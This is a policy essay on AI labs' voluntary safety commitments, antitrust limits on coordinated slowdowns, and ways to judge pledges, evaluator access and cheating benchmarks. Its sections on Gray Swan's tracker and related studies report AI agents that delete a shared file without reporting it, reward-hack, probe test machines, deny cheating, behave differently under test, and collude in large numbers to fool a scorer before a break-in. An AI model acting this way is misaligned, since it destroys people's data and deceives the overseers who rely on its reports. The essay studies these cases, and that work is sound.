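Labs could also agree to slow down without waiting for a law. Antitrust authorities are wary of such agreements because competitors can profit from restraint even if it makes nobody safer. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm sells 20 units and earns 400. If they agree to sell only 15 each, the price rises from 60 to 70 and each earns 450, so both would want the agreement even if it didn't reduce harm. Buyers lose 350 and the firms together gain 100, so the agreement is worth having only if it reduces expected harm by more than 250.

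In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

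The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide on its own to slow down for safety. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The employees gave this pressure as a reason for government action, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as an early sign of collusion.

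The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Executives who praise the same essay haven't necessarily promised one another anything, and companies don't break antitrust law merely by acting alike. Anthropic also released new models in November, so any slowdown did not stop releases entirely. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they found private messages in which the labs agreed on a common pace or release date.

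OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before working to give people confidence in its safety. This conflicts with Amodei's request less than it seems to, because a lab can invite outside evaluators on its own but needs its competitors to agree on a common pace.

The scope of any waiver therefore matters. In its June framework, Anthropic wanted legal protection for labs that share information about threats, ways around safeguards and defensive research. Labs can share this information without developing or selling less. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a much broader exemption that would let companies coordinate a slowdown. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the idea had also reached Congress.

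Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, was suspicious of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. "They're asking for barriers to entry," he said (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The two requests together deserve more scrutiny than either alone, because rules could keep newcomers out while an exemption let the remaining companies stop competing with one another. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

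The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as letters on whether the government would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber didn't publish a count of the answers or name the experts it quoted, so the result is only a rough guide to legal opinion.

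One expert, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case, doubted that courts could weigh safety against lost competition at all. In that case, an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the Court rejected that defense. A direct agreement to slow AI development could fail for the same reason, even if the danger were real. Narrower cooperation has better prospects. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

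A US waiver wouldn't apply in Europe. The EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only comparable protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Labs that sell in both places could therefore be free to discuss a slowdown under US law and still face an EU investigation.

A law that set a common pace would avoid most of the collusion problem, because the government would make the decision. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. But President Trump rejected the labs' September calls for regulation, and the accord he signed later that month sets no pace.

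## Tests for telling risk reduction from strategic signaling

The White House accord leaves AI labs largely to police themselves, so outsiders have to judge each voluntary commitment by its details. Nine questions can help, five about whether a commitment reduces harm and four about whether it gives a firm an advantage over its rivals. A firm can reduce harm and gain an advantage at once, as DuPont did by supporting the ban on CFCs, so evidence of an advantage isn't evidence that the commitment fails to reduce harm.

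### Does the commitment reduce harm?

A commitment is much easier to judge if somebody measures the outcome. Plants had to report their chemical releases, and without those reports researchers could not have discovered that Responsible Care's audits had no detectable effect on emissions. A measured outcome can still mislead if firms shift the harm to something nobody counts, such as a chemical they don't have to report.

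The measurement also needs a credible comparison. Responsible Care looked successful until researchers estimated how its members' plants would have performed without the program. If other firms copy a safeguard, as some labs did with Anthropic's classifiers, the gap between firms narrows, and comparing them can hide the safeguard's benefit.

It also matters who suffers the harm. Companies have more reason to prevent harm to themselves, which may be why Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. A promise to protect other people needs stronger evidence, because the company loses less by breaking it. But a commitment that serves the company's own interests can look more useful than it is, because the company might have prevented the harm anyway. If lawsuits make labs pay for harm to others, labs will have a stronger financial reason to prevent it. OpenAI faces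 a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Outsiders should be able to check the commitment and publish what they find. Sustainable Slopes and the early Responsible Care program had no compulsory outside checks, and neither had much measurable effect. This test can be too lenient if the outsiders check only paperwork. It can also be too strict, since the nuclear industry's inspection program would fail it for keeping grades secret to encourage frank answers, yet that program may well have worked.

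The final test is whether the firm keeps its commitment once doing so hurts its business. Anthropic had made a general promise to pause, but dropped it when its models were getting close to the point where it might have applied. OpenAI did accept a setback when it interrupted training in August 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, the day before the accord.

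A company's sacrifice is good evidence of its motives only if outsiders can estimate how much it gave up. A company that briefly delays a product that wasn't ready gives up little and can earn good publicity. Breaking a promise isn't always evidence of bad faith, because some promises turn out to be unworkable.

### Gray Swan's measure of cheating

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an AI agent exploits a loophole instead of doing its task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

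Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios several times each. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged across the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%.

Most AI safety commitments lack an outcome measure like this one. Gray Swan counts what agents do and gives every developer's models the same test. The results also show that signing the accord is a poor guide to how a company's models behave. OpenAI, Google and xAI all signed it, yet xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's own models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. A fair test of whether the accord changes anything would need models that companies trained after signing it.

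The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the test can't reliably rank the leading models, but the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be due to chance.

Gray Swan also has commercial ties to the companies it grades. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. Gray Swan says Anthropic and OpenAI use its security platform. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* identifies Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. These ties are a good reason for another organization to repeat the test, though they don't show that the scores are biased.

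A developer could lower its score without making its agents more honest. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private, so a developer can't train on the exact scenarios, but it could still train on similar ones. Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test did little to improve Anthropic's models outside that test. A model might also recognize a test and behave better than it would in actual use.

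Some cheating may just become harder to see. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Telling the models not to cheat and warning them of the consequences cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers toward probing the computers that ran the test. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

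The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thoroughly testers look for it. Without those instructions, Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs, whereas two earlier audits found it in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Different models and counting methods may explain part of the gap.

Asking models whether they cheated is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating, and most wouldn't admit it (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human and AI judges can both miss cheating, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

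Even an accurate cheating rate is a poor measure of the risk of rare catastrophes. The rate is an average, so it doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. The number of runs is also far too small. If a model completes 1,000 runs without a catastrophe, its true catastrophe rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual approximation of 3 divided by the number of clean runs. At that rate, a model that carried out a million tasks a day would cause about 3,000 catastrophes a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million clean runs, in conditions similar to those where the catastrophe might occur.

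Those conditions can be very hard to reproduce. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a hacking test. A test of ordinary office and programming tasks might never produce similar behavior.

Small-scale cheating may still be a useful warning. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such a model is likely to cause worse trouble when the stakes are higher. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A high cheating rate is therefore a better reason to worry about a model than a low rate is to trust it.

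### Does it protect the firm from rivals?

A rule is more likely to be a moat if it raises rivals' costs more than the firm's own, but a useful rule can do that too. If one lab tests its models for dangerous abilities and another doesn't, a law requiring the tests will cost the second lab more, because it had been saving money by exposing other people to the risk.

A firm that publishes its safety methods, as Anthropic did with its method for reducing blackmail, helps rivals catch up. But secrecy can also serve safety, since a detailed description of a filter could help people get around it. Publication can also be strategic if the method works well only for a company with enormous computing power.

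One test is who set the threshold at which a safeguard applies. AI labs mostly set these thresholds themselves and can remove them, as Anthropic did with one in February 2026. But a self-imposed threshold can still restrict a company, as OpenAI's "Critical" level of hacking ability may have done in August 2026. A threshold set by an outside body isn't necessarily independent, because lawmakers can copy a number that a company suggested.

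The most revealing question is whether a lab would still want a safety rule if its rivals could comply cheaply. Nobody can observe this directly, but the lab's response to proposed amendments gives some indication. Suppose a lab supports compulsory testing, and a legislator proposes a free public testing service for every developer. If the tests are good, a lab that mainly wants to reduce risk should welcome the service, while one that wants a moat will look for reasons to oppose it.

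The answer can mislead if the cheap version is also weak. An environmental group could reasonably oppose a label like the Chilean timber industry's even if it wants forest protection to be as cheap as possible. A firm may also support exemptions for small companies because they were never a threat, so its view of concessions to its closest competitors is much more informative.

### How much a signal should change one's mind

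Call a firm serious if it would keep its safeguards when they became expensive. An outsider who thinks a particular firm is equally likely to be serious or unserious can update that judgment with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (share of serious firms that send the signal ÷ share of unserious firms that send it)

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be serious or unserious, and 90% of serious firms and 80% of unserious ones make a certain pledge. If the firm makes the pledge, the odds that it is serious are 90 to 80, a probability of about 53%. If 60% of serious firms and 10% of unserious ones accept a burdensome outside check, the odds for a firm that accepts it are 6 to 1, or about 86%. These rates are invented, since nobody has a list of AI companies known to be serious.

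| Signal | Serious firms that send it | Unserious firms that send it | Probability of seriousness if the firm sends it | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Costly check | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

With these numbers, almost everyone makes the pledge, so an outsider learns much more from a refusal than from a pledge.

The result for the outside evaluation depends mostly on how many unserious firms would accept it. If a company can limit what the evaluator sees and redact the report, perhaps 40% of unserious firms would accept, and the probability that a firm accepting the evaluation is serious falls from 86% to 60%. A second signal also adds little evidence if it tends to accompany the first. A lab that has already prepared its offices and records for one evaluator may let in another with almost no extra effort.

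A serious firm's safeguards can still fail. Suppose they work half the time, and an unserious firm's work 10% of the time. If a firm is equally likely to be either kind, its safeguard has a 30% chance of working. The pledge raises this to 31% and the costly check to 44%. So even a strong signal of good intentions leaves a lot of doubt about harm, and testing the safeguard directly would usually be more informative.

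### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

The table applies the nine questions to the accord of September 2026 and to the access that Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators.

| Question | White House Accord | Evaluators' access |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone measure the outcome? | Mostly not, though outsiders could count disclosed hacking incidents | Partly; METR has measured how fast Anthropic's AI is improving, but not harm |
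| Is there a credible comparison? | No; the companies signed together, and some were already taking some of the steps | Only with Anthropic's own past |
| Who suffers the harm? | Mostly people outside the companies | Mostly people outside the companies |
| Can an outsider check and publish? | An outsider checks the controls and reports to the board; publication isn't among the four layers | Yes, subject to redactions, and at OpenAI also to an agreed scope and requests for delay |
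| Does it hold once it costs something? | Too early to know; there are no penalties | Barely tested at Anthropic; OpenAI narrowed one project, according to Apollo |
| Do rivals' costs rise by more? | No, because it is voluntary | Not now; they could if a law required evaluators and few were available |
| Is the method shared freely? | The text is public, and the signatories plan to develop standards together | Any lab can copy the arrangement, but much of the evidence stays private |
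| Who set the threshold? | The signatories and the White House, without any numbers | Each company agrees terms with its evaluators and keeps some control over redactions |
| Would the firm want it if rivals could comply cheaply? | Probably, since it already costs them all little | Probably in Anthropic's case, since Amodei wants every frontier lab to do the same |

These answers give little reason to think the accord is a moat. It probably improves the whole industry's reputation and perhaps reduces pressure for a law, and companies that didn't sign share both benefits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that one stated aim is to give companies, their customers and the public confidence in the technology. Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. Congress was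 therefore unlikely to act soon, so the companies may not have needed the accord to head off a law.

Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people. That committee could make the accord more useful by collecting reports of every signatory's hacking incidents and publishing them using a common definition, so that outsiders could track at least one outcome.

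Outside evaluators have already given the public some new information. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version made this claim with less certainty. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but only someone with access to the private report could have noticed how close the figure was to two.

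METR published its own assessment on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the work took eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which is better than trusting Anthropic's alone but much worse than being able to check the calculation.

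This episode was a weak test of whether Anthropic would accept a finding against its interests, because METR's estimate supported the company's public position. Amodei was already arguing that AI was speeding up its own development and that labs should slow down. A harder test would be a report, just before a profitable release, that an important safeguard had failed.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some lab staff. An accountant with similar personal ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

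Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and METR took no payment for its assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. These safeguards address financial ties but not friendships. Gyges wrote before the November assessment, and METR's willingness to correct Anthropic's wording is modest evidence that it can be independent. The objection about power is harder to answer, because a lab can dismiss its evaluators, while a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

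Access isn't enough by itself either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests. Gray Swan and METR could each partly make up for what the other misses. Gray Swan can run the same test on every company's models but sees only how they behave, while METR can see why a lab made a decision but does work that another organization can't easily repeat.

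### A feasible study of safety frameworks

To study whether safety frameworks change outcomes, researchers could first ask whether a framework led a lab to adopt a safeguard it wouldn't have adopted otherwise, then whether the safeguard worked.

The second step is easier because an evaluator inside a lab could test one model with the safeguard on and off, using the same attacks. For the first step, the evaluator could use dated plans, budgets and interviews to find out whether staff would have built the safeguard without the framework. Documents from before the framework would be better evidence than interviews, since people who worked on a framework may overestimate its influence.

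Researchers could compare hazards that a framework covers with hazards it leaves out. Suppose one lab's framework starts requiring biological safeguards but doesn't mention sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers could measure both biological risk and sycophancy at that lab and at other labs where no such requirement took effect.

| Share of tests failed | Before | After | Fall |
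|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with the requirement, biological misuse | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| Lab with the requirement, sycophancy | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Other labs, biological misuse | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Other labs, sycophancy | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

Failures on biological misuse fell by 7 points more than failures on sycophancy at the lab with the requirement, and by 2 points more at the other labs. The researchers would credit the requirement with the remaining 5 points. This comparison removes the effects of general improvements at each lab and industry-wide progress on biological safeguards. The estimate would exaggerate the benefit if the lab moved staff from sycophancy to biology, and understate it if the other labs copied the new safeguards.

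Gray Swan's tracker could supply some of the data, since it already covers sycophancy as well as biological misuse for 54 models. The researchers should choose the hazards, dates and calculations before seeing the results. Otherwise they could try many combinations and report whichever made the frameworks look best or worst.

The small number of firms limits how certain the answer could be. Suppose a requirement takes effect at one of 12 labs, and that lab then improves more than all the others. If the requirement had no effect and each lab was equally likely to come first, this would happen one time in 12, or about 8%, so even the best possible result would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Counting several models from each lab doesn't fully solve this, because models from one company share staff, data and training methods. Requirements that take effect at different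 labs on different dates would help more.

Models also change quickly. A lab may introduce a new requirement, a new model and a new training method in the same month, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers should retest old models alongside new ones, so that changes in the test aren't mistaken for changes in the models. Labs would have to keep retired models available, at least to evaluators. New laws also complicate the comparison by requiring some of the same safeguards at every large lab.

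Rare harms are the hardest to study. Suppose the industry averages four serious incidents a year, and safety frameworks cut this to two. Researchers would need roughly 12 years of data from before the change and 12 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then the original models would be obsolete. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to count more common events, such as agents entering systems without permission or deleting files they shouldn't.

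Public reports give some idea of what this data might look like. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 incidents that users have described online, from wasted effort to lost data. An AI classifier rated 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and a popular model will attract more of them even if it is safer. To compare models, researchers would need to divide each model's count by its usage, which labs usually keep secret. Embedded evaluators could calculate those rates without publishing the usage figures, if every lab agreed on what counts as an incident.
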